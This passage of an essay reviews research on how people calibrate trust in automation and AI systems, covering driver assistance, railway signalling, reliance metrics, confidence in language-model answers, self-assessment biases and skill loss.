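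In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, fifteen drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that drivers never encounter on the road tend to drop out of their mental models, even if they have read about them. A limitation that appears on one drive in 50 has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in ten drives.

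### How distrusted automation stays distrusted

So far the operator has kept using the automation and adding to her sample. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which trust affects use and use affects trust. Operators are unlikely to use a system they distrust. If they don't use it, they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more.

Two hypothetical operators each get 80 per cent of tasks right by hand and know it. The automatic controller gets 90 per cent right, but one operator believes it gets 82 per cent right and the other believes 78. The first switches it on, sees it succeed about nine times in ten and raises her estimate towards 90. The second works by hand, so he gets no evidence to correct his estimate and still believes 78 a year later. The gap between their estimates has grown from 4 points to about 12, and he makes ten more errors than she does in every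 100 tasks.

If the controller instead gets only 70 per cent right, the first operator finds this out by using it and goes back to manual work, which the second never left. So where operators can see the results, the loop tends to correct overtrust and preserve distrust. Where results are hard to see, it may not correct overtrust either. Lee and See add that because people tend to check trusted automation less, their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

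Early bad luck can have the same effect as an unfavourable first opinion. The chance of at least one failure in the first five uses is 23 per cent for automation that is 95 per cent reliable, and 41 per cent for automation that is 90 per cent reliable. An operator who gives up at the first failure will often abandon a machine that performs better than he does, after too few uses to judge its reliability.

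Some evidence suggests that starting points matter this much. In research that Lee and See review, people who began with unreliable automation trusted and used it less even after it improved. Trust was also more resilient when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. Lee and See suggest that the loop may explain these findings, as well as operators' tendency to settle into fully manual or fully automatic control. The loop should matter less for AI systems that display their advice whether or not anyone follows it, since people can keep checking advice they reject.

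Operators can also break the loop deliberately. Lee and See mention exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. This does little harm in a simulated pasteurization plant but could delay trains on a working railway.

### Railway signallers and a route setter they rated below themselves

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British signallers who supervise a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't indicate which route it will set next. Signallers can turn it off, bar it from a section of track or set a route before it does. Like the operator at the pump, a signaller who sets the route first doesn't see what ARS would have done.

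The researchers observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience with ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. In each of 24 sessions of 90 minutes, an observer recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing, and the signallers rated ARS on 19 statements afterwards. Sessions at each workstation took place at the same time of day, so the signallers there should have faced almost identical traffic.

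The signallers differed widely in how they worked with ARS. They spent between 1 and 19 per cent of a session intervening and between 4 and 66 per cent on things other than signalling. One signaller didn't use ARS at all. The researchers attribute most of the variation to differences between individuals, but one man, observed twice on the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more in one session than in the other.

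The signallers' answers give more detail than a single trust score would. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Most considered it less competent than a signaller. They still left it on and stepped in when they thought it necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison rule, but it makes sense if people can combine the two options.

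Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and were more likely to say that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The groups did not differ in their ratings of its competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical work than reliability and competence, which laboratory studies have emphasised.

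That conclusion needs caution because only thirteen people took part and, with 19 statements and three kinds of activity to compare, about three differences would reach statistical significance by chance alone, compared with the nine that did. Competence may also have dropped out because the signallers agreed about it. If they all think ARS is good in normal running and poor in disruption, those opinions can't explain why some intervene more than others, though competence could still be the main reason any of them intervene at all.

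Operators' ratings of automation can be inaccurate. Signallers who seldom intervened were more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not indicate which route it will set. Perhaps they could predict its actions so well that they felt informed.

The study didn't measure whether ARS would have done better if left alone, so it can't show that the interventions were disuse, as Balfe and colleagues assume. Signallers aim to minimise delay, so the study would have needed to compare delays with and without the intervention on the same traffic. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the signaller who intervened for 19 per cent of his session was wasting his effort or preventing delays that his colleagues let happen.

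### Whether calibration requires a performance score

Researchers disagree about whether they need performance scores to study trust calibration. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, holds that assessing calibration directly means comparing trust with independent evidence of how the system performs. Walker and colleagues argue that assessing the balance between trust and capability gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation than measuring that balance objectively.

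Their view has some merit, because drivers act on their own sense of what the car can do, and a score they have never seen can't explain what they did. But their examples rely on facts about performance. They call a driver well calibrated when he gets ready to take over because he expects the car to ask him to, and poorly calibrated when he distrusts an automated car that drives safely. To apply the second description, somebody must first establish that the car drives safely. They also ask researchers to state how they measured trust in relation to the automation's performance, so their disagreement with Rehman is smaller than it first appears.

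In his own survey, Rehman asked 342 AI users in South Korea to rate, among other things, how much they trusted one AI system they had used and whether their trust matched its performance. People who trusted their system more were more convinced that their trust was well calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63, where 0 means no association). Those who felt well calibrated said they relied on the system more (0.60), though one of the three calibration items was "I rely on the system appropriately", which may have inflated this figure.

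As Rehman acknowledges, people who trust a system may feel sure that their trust is justified even when it is excessive. An officer on the *Royal Majesty* would probably have said that his trust in the GPS matched its performance. The survey doesn't show whether respondents' trust was justified, and nobody can check now because it did not record which systems they had in mind. Self-assessed calibration is therefore useful evidence only of how justified people feel in relying on a system.

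Objective measures of reliance also have problems, which Raees and Papangelis describe. Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI system or switch to its answer. Suppose the system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One user accepts all 80 correct answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 80 times, but the first user gets every question right and the second gets only 60 right.

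Ten of the 22 studies in the review use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. That would distinguish these two users. But under this view, reliance is also appropriate when people already had the right answer and the program happened to give the same one.

Another ten use a stricter approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which looks only at cases where the advice could have made a difference. *Relative AI reliance* concerns cases that a person first got wrong and the program got right, and measures how often the person switches to the correct answer. *Relative self-reliance* concerns cases that the person first got right and the program got wrong, and measures how often the person stands firm. Someone who switches in 8 of 10 cases of the first kind, but stands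 firm in only 2 of 5 of the second, makes good use of correct advice and is easily misled by bad advice. (The remaining two studies ask whether the technology's influence on people's decisions is beneficial or harmful.)

These scores require a person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may change how she treats it. They also measure behaviour rather than the beliefs behind it. Someone who keeps a wrong answer may have believed that the program was worse than she was, or may have known that it was better and kept her answer anyway. To tell whether her beliefs are calibrated, a researcher has to ask how accurate she expects the program and herself to be, and then measure the accuracy of both on the same cases.

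## How people misjudge automation

An operator can misjudge how often automation succeeds, as when a radiologist thinks that a program reads 75 per cent of scans correctly when it reads 90 per cent correctly. An operator can also misjudge where and why automation fails. Suppose a second radiologist knows that the program is 90 per cent accurate, but thinks its errors fall on children's scans when they fall on blurred ones. He will double-check the wrong scans, and telling him the program's overall accuracy would not help, because he already knows it.

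Antilock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, show how dangerous the second mistake can be. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training*, recalls Charles Farmer and colleagues' 1997 study of fatal crashes. Some drivers unfamiliar with antilock brakes were so surprised by their behavior that they accidentally kept them from working, which caused crashes or made them worse. The brakes were working as designed, and a driver could have known exactly how seldom they broke down and still made this mistake.

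### The expectation of perfection

In laboratory tasks, people often underestimate automation that is good but imperfect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite several studies that found this, including one from 2001 by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang. Errors disproportionately affected people's estimates of an aid's reliability and made them less willing to rely on it, even though people may diagnose better with the aid than without it.

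The usual explanation is the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that machines will perform flawlessly. Lucas and colleagues think people commonly expect this until they have seen a system at work or have other data about it. They add that people may trust a system quickly because they stand to benefit from it, and give the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its output before learning that it invented citations. Expecting flawless performance could therefore lead people to overestimate a system before its first error and underestimate it afterwards.

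According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers who built a questionnaire for the schema found that it has two largely separate parts, high expectations and the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after an error.

A small calculation suggests why. Two operators are each 90 per cent sure that a new alarm never errs. If it does err, the first thinks, it is probably right 95 per cent of the time. The second thinks that an alarm that errs at all must be broken and no better than a coin toss. Then it makes one mistake. Both now know it is imperfect, so the first expects 95 per cent from it and the second expects 50. They started with almost equally high expectations and differed only in what they thought an imperfect machine would be like. (The numbers are invented.)

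In a warehouse experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, when it was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. People who were told 60 or 75 underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 came closer to the true figure. This suggests that high expectations alone don't make people judge errors too severely, since the estimates of the 90 per cent group would then have ended up well below 75. Someone who is told "90 per cent" has also been told that one answer in ten will be wrong, so an error is not very surprising. It is harder to explain why people who were given the correct figure still underestimated the aid.

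*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) questions whether people favour machines. In three experiments, on loan decisions, X-rays and industrial process control, participants had support from an AI system, a conventional decision support system or a human. They generally trusted the human more than either machine. This counts against a general bias towards technology, though a person can trust a colleague more and still expect the machine to make fewer mistakes.

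### What a single error does to trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how trust changes after each use. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They later saw 40 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they chose the picture they thought they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. They knew that the aid could be wrong, but not how often.

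| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice cost about three times as much trust as right advice earned. It is tempting to conclude that people are unfair to machines and will end up underestimating them, but a perfectly sensible learner would react in much the same way. One simple model of learning is the *delta rule*, which Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) discuss in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* After each use, a person moves their estimate some fraction of the way towards what just happened:

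*new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)*

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *a* is the learning rate. Someone whose estimate is 0.75 raises it by 0.25*a* after a success and lowers it by 0.75*a* after a failure, which is three times as much. Over many uses her estimate still settles around the true reliability, because successes are more common than failures. The larger effect of failures is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. (The rule doesn't fit perfectly. It implies that a failure should weigh relatively more with a 90 per cent aid than with a 70 per cent one, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference.)

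People also judge an aid partly by what happens to them after it gives advice, which is harder to defend as good learning. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*. When people had the right answer and the aid advised the wrong one, their trust in it fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched, although the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases.

The effect of advice on people's trust also depended on whether their own answer was right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person was wrong, but by only 1.2 when the person was already right. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person had been right, but this effect was weaker and may be due to chance. If the first effect carries over to real work, a skilled operator will gain trust in a good aid more slowly than a novice, because she needs its help less often. In the comparison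 rule, *T* would then be lower for the people whose *S* is high.

People still trusted the better aids more. After the last pair, their trust averaged 57 for the 70 per cent aid, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid.

### Errors on easy cases

People lose more trust in automation when it fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006, in experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite. Participants looked for targets with an aid that erred either on easy trials or only on difficult ones. Those who saw it err on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall.

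These participants judged how the aid would do on difficult targets by how it had done on easy ones. That inference is reasonable when judging people, since a trainee who misses an obvious fracture will probably miss a faint one too. But a machine can miss easy targets and still do well on difficult ones. Suppose an aid finds 90 per cent of easy targets and 70 per cent of difficult ones, and an operator finds 99 and 50 per cent. She should ignore the aid on easy targets and follow it on difficult ones. If its misses on easy targets lead her to ignore it on all targets, she will find only 50 of every 100 difficult targets instead of 70.

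*Learning From the Slips of Others* attributes the effect to salience, since errors stand out more on easier tasks. An operator can also recognise an error unaided only if she knows the right answer. She therefore notices the machine's mistakes mainly on tasks she is good at, where she needs its help least, and misses them on tasks she finds difficult. As a result, she may underestimate the machine on tasks she is good at and overestimate it on difficult ones.

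### Drivers who seldom see a failure

Concern about drivers of partly automated cars is mostly that they trust the automation too much. Walker and colleagues note that the US road safety agency and the Dutch Safety Board have linked crashes, some of them fatal, to overtrust in driver assistance and automated driving systems. Before drivers use such a system, they form ideas about it from the media and from people they know. A driver who then watches a film while the car steers learns little about the system, because he isn't observing what it does.

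Walker and colleagues expect misconceptions to increase as the technology becomes more reliable and works on more kinds of road. This is plausible because drivers who encounter fewer failures have fewer chances to learn what causes them. In the road study with adaptive cruise control, drivers' trust never fell substantially, even as they forgot the limitations they had not encountered.

That trust may have been entirely justified on the route in the study. Someone who has commuted on the same motorway for a year can know very well how reliably his car keeps its lane there, but not how reliably it does so on a road under repair where the markings are missing. If he assumes the car will do as well in the roadworks, he will be badly wrong about where the system fails, even though his estimate for the motorway is accurate.

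Crash investigations are good evidence that overtrust can kill, but they can't show how common overtrust is, because they cover only cases in which something went wrong. Drivers who distrust a reliable system and leave it off don't appear in them.

### Confident answers from language models

Users of a language model have even less to judge it by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how likely a model's answers were to be right with how likely people thought they were to be right. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

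The researchers also extracted the probability that each model assigned to its own answer. Models compute these probabilities as they generate text, but users normally don't see them.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models had written without special instructions. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy (poor calibration) and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones (very little resolution). When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for it only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better on calibration or resolution.

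In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But they were no better at picking out the correct ones, with a score of 54 per cent for the long explanations and 57 for the bare statements. (How sure the model claimed to be also affected people's estimates, which makes it a possible remedy.)

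The overestimates may be larger in this study than in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so they included far more low-confidence answers than usual, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Anyone who expected a model's normal accuracy would have overestimated it. The poor resolution is harder to explain this way, because a wide range of difficulty should have made it easier to tell good answers from bad.

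Overestimating the models did not usually lead people to the worse option either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82 per cent of the time. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. People who know little about a subject can be far too confident in a mediocre program and still be right to follow it.

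All three models are now old. Newer ones answer more questions of this kind correctly, so the same confidence in them would be less of an overestimate. But people may be no better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Why the picture is hard to form

The quality of a person's writing is a fair clue to what they know. Koch (2026) notes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that a novice's essay typically reads like one. Language models weaken this clue because they can produce equally polished explanations for right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

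More confident answers can even be less accurate. Koch cites a study of fact-checking in several languages by Qazi and colleagues, in which smaller models expressed more confidence than larger ones but were less accurate. A user who chose between two models by how sure they sounded might pick the worse one.

Uneven ability adds to the problem, because users need a separate estimate for each kind of task. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves suggest that such estimates are hard to build up. Participants sorted shapes with the help of aids. When an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time and one that was right 50 per cent of the time appeared in separate sessions, each with its own avatar, people could adjust to each in turn. When the researchers mixed three aids at random, their reliability had less influence on how people performed. Someone who asks a language model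 about tax, French grammar and an old film in one afternoon is in a similar position, without any avatars to mark the change. (The comparison is loose, since Zhang and colleagues measured performance on shapes and did not ask people what they believed about each aid.)

People can also overestimate AI agents because errors accumulate over the many steps of a task. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error only 36 per cent of the time, if the steps are independent and it doesn't correct its own mistakes. A user who checks a few steps, finds them all correct and expects the same of the finished task will greatly overestimate the chance that it is correct.

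### Beliefs that outlast an update

An accurate belief about automation becomes wrong if the automation changes. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment it went from either 90 or 60 per cent to 75 per cent after 40 ships. In another it dropped from 90 per cent to as low as 30 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered.

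The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the changes and did not fully catch up. The aid's latest result also had a large effect on them. The delta rule shows why it is hard to avoid both problems. Suppose a program improves from 60 to 75 per cent. After 20 more uses, an operator with a learning rate of 0.02 will expect only about 65 per cent from it. An operator with a rate of 0.1 will expect about 73 per cent, but chance will keep moving her estimate up or down by around 10 points, compared with about 4 for the slower learner. People who notice an update quickly will therefore also tend to overreact to a chance run of errors.

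First impressions of automation can persist even with immediate feedback. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even though their own performance rose and fell with it.

A software update can change which cases a program gets wrong as well as how often it is right. For example, a new version of a scan-reading program might be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. It might now handle blurred scans well but make new mistakes on scans from one older type of machine. A radiologist who had learned to double-check blurred scans will keep doing so and miss the new errors. A colleague who never learned where the old version failed has no such habit to unlearn. If the screen looks the same, neither has any reason to suspect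 a change.

### Which way the error runs

Much of this comes down to which failures an operator notices and which successes she mistakes for failures. For every 100 uses, the number of successes she thinks she has seen is

*true successes + failures she missed − successes she took for failures*

Suppose a program is right 85 times in 100. An operator who can't easily check its answers notices only 5 of the 15 failures, so it appears to be right 95 per cent of the time. Another operator notices all 15, but she also rejects 10 correct answers because she is sure of her own wrong ones. To her the program appears to be right 75 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

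Operators are therefore most likely to overestimate automation when its failures are rare or hard to recognise, as they are for drivers on a familiar road and for people who ask a language model about things they don't know. High initial expectations, polished output and unannounced declines in performance also make overestimates more likely. Operators are most likely to underestimate automation when its failures are obvious, especially if they find the task easy, followed the bad advice, or believe that a machine that makes any errors must be broken. They are also likely to underestimate it after a poor start or an unannounced improvement, and if they have stopped using it, they may never discover their mistake.

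Misjudging the program's accuracy by 10 points does not necessarily lead either operator to a bad choice. If both know their own accuracy, the first wrongly prefers the program only if her accuracy is between 85 and 95 per cent, and the second wrongly prefers her own judgement only if hers is between 75 and 85 per cent.

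## How people misjudge their own ability

In an experiment, Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, even though the system drew on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

People who trust themselves more than an equally accurate machine may be overrating themselves or underrating the machine. Suppose a person and her machine are both right 75 per cent of the time. She may rate herself at 85 per cent and the machine at 75, or herself at 75 and the machine at 65. Her self-confidence exceeds her trust in the machine by 10 points either way, but she has misjudged her own ability only in the first case.

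Riley (1996) found that students tended to be more confident in themselves than pilots were, and less inclined to give tasks to automation, which they tended to distrust. The usual explanation is that the pilots were more familiar with automation. That may be why they trusted it more, but here too, the difference in confidence doesn't show whether the students were overconfident or the pilots too modest.

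High confidence can also be justified. For example, drivers who know a city's streets have less need of a navigation aid. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) found that such an aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where their self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

### Why people may favour themselves

*A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids* (van Dongen and van Maanen, 2013) attributes reliance partly to the fact that people know the reasons for their own answers but seldom the reasons for the machine's. *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (van Maanen, 2010) describes a related experiment in which 79 students predicted the next number in a sequence. The sequence mostly repeated a pattern, but a tenth of the numbers were changed at random so that nobody could always be right. A decision aid made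 its own predictions and was right about 70 per cent of the time. The students saw the correct number after every trial, and after each block of 100 trials they estimated how often they and the aid had been right.

On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated how understandable their own reasoning was at 0.64 and the aid's at −0.93. The larger this difference, the more often they kept their own answer when the aid disagreed, even after van Maanen controlled for how reliable they thought they and the aid were. They were also more likely to blame temporary or uncontrollable causes for their own errors than for the aid's. An operator who blames her mistake on a moment's distraction has little reason to lower her opinion of her own ability, but she may judge the machine fully responsible for the same mistake.

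However, these students on average underestimated their own accuracy by 4 percentage points and the aid's by 7. They therefore rated themselves 3 points higher relative to the aid than the true scores warranted. The preference that Liu, Fuld and Wickens found could have arisen in the same way.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999. They tested people on logical reasoning, grammar and humour, and asked them how they had done compared with others. People in the bottom quarter had on average outscored about 12 per cent of the others, but thought they had outscored 62 per cent. The best performers placed themselves slightly too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skill to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack it don't notice their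 mistakes.

The finding about rank matters less for an operator, because her choice whether to rely on a machine depends on her score. An inspector may wrongly believe she is better than most of her colleagues and still know that she misses three faults in ten, which is the figure she needs to compare herself with a machine.

Critics object that much of the pattern would appear even if poor performers judged their own ability as well as everyone else does. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that it could come from two simpler causes, people's general tendency to think themselves above average and *regression to the mean*. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers on any one test include many people who were unlucky and whose ability is higher than their score suggests. If they estimate their ability correctly, they will appear to overestimate it. Similarly, the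 highest scorers include many people who were lucky, and who will appear to underestimate their ability if they estimate it correctly.

If everyone has a two-in-three chance of getting each of six questions right and expects to get four right, nobody misjudges their ability. But by luck alone, 32 per cent will score below four and seem overconfident, with an average of 44 per cent correct. Another 35 per cent will score five or six and seem too modest, with an average of 88 per cent. On a test of 600 questions, luck would largely even out and the apparent misjudgements would almost disappear.

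This means the familiar pattern is weak evidence that poor performers judge themselves badly, though it doesn't show that they judge themselves well. A better method is to sort people by their scores on one set of questions and compare their estimates with their scores on another, because bad luck on the first set shouldn't carry over to the second.

### Do people who overestimate themselves rely less on AI?

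Luck also complicates the most direct evidence that overestimating oneself leads to disuse. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with four possible answers, saw an AI system's advice on each question and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct, and the researchers grouped them by whether their estimate was too low, exactly right or too high.

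| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Correct by luck alone, in the imaginary group above | 88% | 67% | 44% |

People who overestimated themselves followed the AI less and did much worse. They would have got 67 per cent right by copying the AI's answers every time. He et al. conclude that overrating their own performance makes people rely too little on the AI, which lowers their accuracy.

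The influence could also run the other way, with people's reliance on the AI affecting whether they count as overestimators. For example, a man and a woman might each expect to get four of the six questions right but get only two right alone. If he accepts all the AI's advice and she keeps her own answers, he ends with four and she ends with two, so only she counts as an overestimator, although both had the same expectation. She may have ignored the AI for a different reason, such as impatience. Because the same six questions determined people's accuracy, their reliance and the group they fell into, some of the differences between the groups would have appeared whatever people believed about themselves.

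One result fits poorly with overconfidence. People who cling to their own answers should keep them when they are right and the AI is wrong. On average, the overestimators did so in only 27 per cent of such cases, compared with 41 per cent for people who judged themselves accurately and 67 per cent for the underestimators. The overestimators were poor at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, as one would expect of any group with low scores, whatever the cause of those scores.

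The same caution applies to the Dunning-Kruger pattern in the study. Of the 63 people with the lowest scores, 73 per cent overestimated themselves, compared with 11 per cent of the 63 with the highest. But someone who gets everything right can't overestimate their score, and in the imaginary group the corresponding figures would be 100 per cent and zero.

An earlier study by Schaffer and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, avoids part of the problem because it didn't sort people by how far their estimates missed their scores. Participants played a game with an intelligent assistant. Those who considered themselves very familiar with that kind of task said they trusted the assistant more, but relied on it less. This supports the idea that self-confidence reduces reliance, but doesn't show that the confidence was excessive. It remains plausible that overestimation leads to disuse, as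 the comparison rule predicts, but the gaps in the table probably exaggerate the effect.

### Ability with the automation

The participants in that study estimated how well they had done after receiving the AI's advice, so their answers describe their performance with the AI. But self-confidence, as the comparison rule uses it, is a belief about performance without the AI. An operator needs an estimate of her unaided performance to decide whether to take over, and estimates of both to decide whether the automation improves her work.

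People may mistake an aid's help for their own ability without noticing. In van Maanen's experiment, students who made their predictions before seeing the aid's prediction thought they had been right 48.5 per cent of the time, while those who saw the aid's prediction first thought they had been right 63.1 per cent of the time. The second group's estimate was probably higher because their predictions already drew on the aid's.

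*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly skilled people can misjudge what a tool does for them. In this randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of about five years listed 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

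Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. But even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent saving they thought they had made. Experience did little to correct them, perhaps because developers never do the same task twice under equal conditions, so they can't compare the times. They could have underestimated their speed without AI or overestimated it with AI. Either mistake would make the tools look better than they were and so lead to misuse, whereas the error that Liu, Fuld and Wickens found would lead to disuse.

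METR has since tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimates that developers from the first trial now take 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, though both margins of error include no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the tools look less helpful than they are. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore doesn't show how current tools affect developers' speed. A developer who wrongly believed then that AI saved her 20 per cent may be roughly right now, without having learned anything about her own speed.

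### Feeling more capable after using AI

Using an AI system can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first of two experiments, 200 people could request a plan written by ChatGPT. Those who did became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves.

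People in that experiment chose whether to receive advice, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from differences between those who wanted it and those who didn't. The second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Their extra confidence was therefore a poor sign that they had noticed the missing step. It is less clear that they overestimated their unaided ability, because the researchers asked them, "How confident were you in planning this event?" Someone who has just planned a trip with a chatbot might reasonably include the chatbot's help in their answer.

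Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there when they later worked without it. An operator who has spent a morning with an assistant that sounds very sure might then overrule a better machine in the afternoon.

### Is AI making the Dunning-Kruger effect stronger?

Koch, an independent researcher who reviewed the literature up to March 2026, thinks it is too simple to say, as many do, that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect by giving unskilled people polished work to be proud of. His main evidence comes from Fernandes and colleagues (2026), who gave people reasoning problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the first of their two studies, with 246 participants, people using a language model scored about 3 points higher than a standard baseline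 but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The Dunning-Kruger effect predicts that the weakest performers will overestimate themselves the most. With AI they no longer did, and the difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared.

AI can improve people's work much more than their understanding of it. If they still judge themselves by the work, they rate themselves higher, and their self-assessment becomes a worse guide to what they could do alone. Koch calls this *metacognitive decoupling*. Weak and strong users may then feel about equally able because they are judging themselves by equally good work.

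Koch's account explains why people might overestimate themselves more evenly, but the evidence for it is weaker than its name suggests. An overestimate of 4 points at every level of performance could mean that everyone scored about the same and thought they had done about equally well, as Koch's explanation implies. It could also mean that people who scored 10 thought they had scored 14 and people who scored 14 thought they had scored 18, so they had a good idea of who had done better. Koch also doesn't report how far people without AI overestimated themselves on these problems, so the 4 points alone can't show that AI made calibration worse. His model is best read as a set of predictions, which he says researchers need to test in coding, writing and medicine.

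### When an old estimate expires

An operator's belief about her own ability can be correct when she forms it and become wrong as her skill declines. Suppose she gets 90 per cent of cases right by hand and the automation gets 80. To save time, she leaves routine cases to the automation and plans to handle important ones herself. After two years with little practice, her unaided accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent, but she still believes it is 90. When an important case comes up, she takes over, which raises the chance of an error from 20 per cent to 30.

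An operator may not notice that her skill is declining, because she seldom works without the automation. She sees the good results that she and the automation produce together. If she takes those as evidence of her own skill, she may rate it more highly while it declines.

A school experiment that Koch summarises shows how far aided and unaided performance can diverge. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students access to tutoring systems based on GPT-4. With the plain version, students did 48 per cent better during practice but scored 17 per cent worse than the control group once it was taken away. These students were learning new material, so the result shows a failure to develop a skill, not the loss of an established one. An experienced operator may lose less skill, or lose it more slowly, but a novice who trains with automation may never have had an accurate estimate of their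 unaided ability.

Short periods of manual work may help people maintain the skill. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people who took back monitoring of the engine instruments for ten minutes were much better afterwards at detecting the automation's failures. The improvement could come from renewed attention as much as from practice, but it suggests that people's ability to catch errors depends on what they have been doing recently.

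### Where people underestimate themselves

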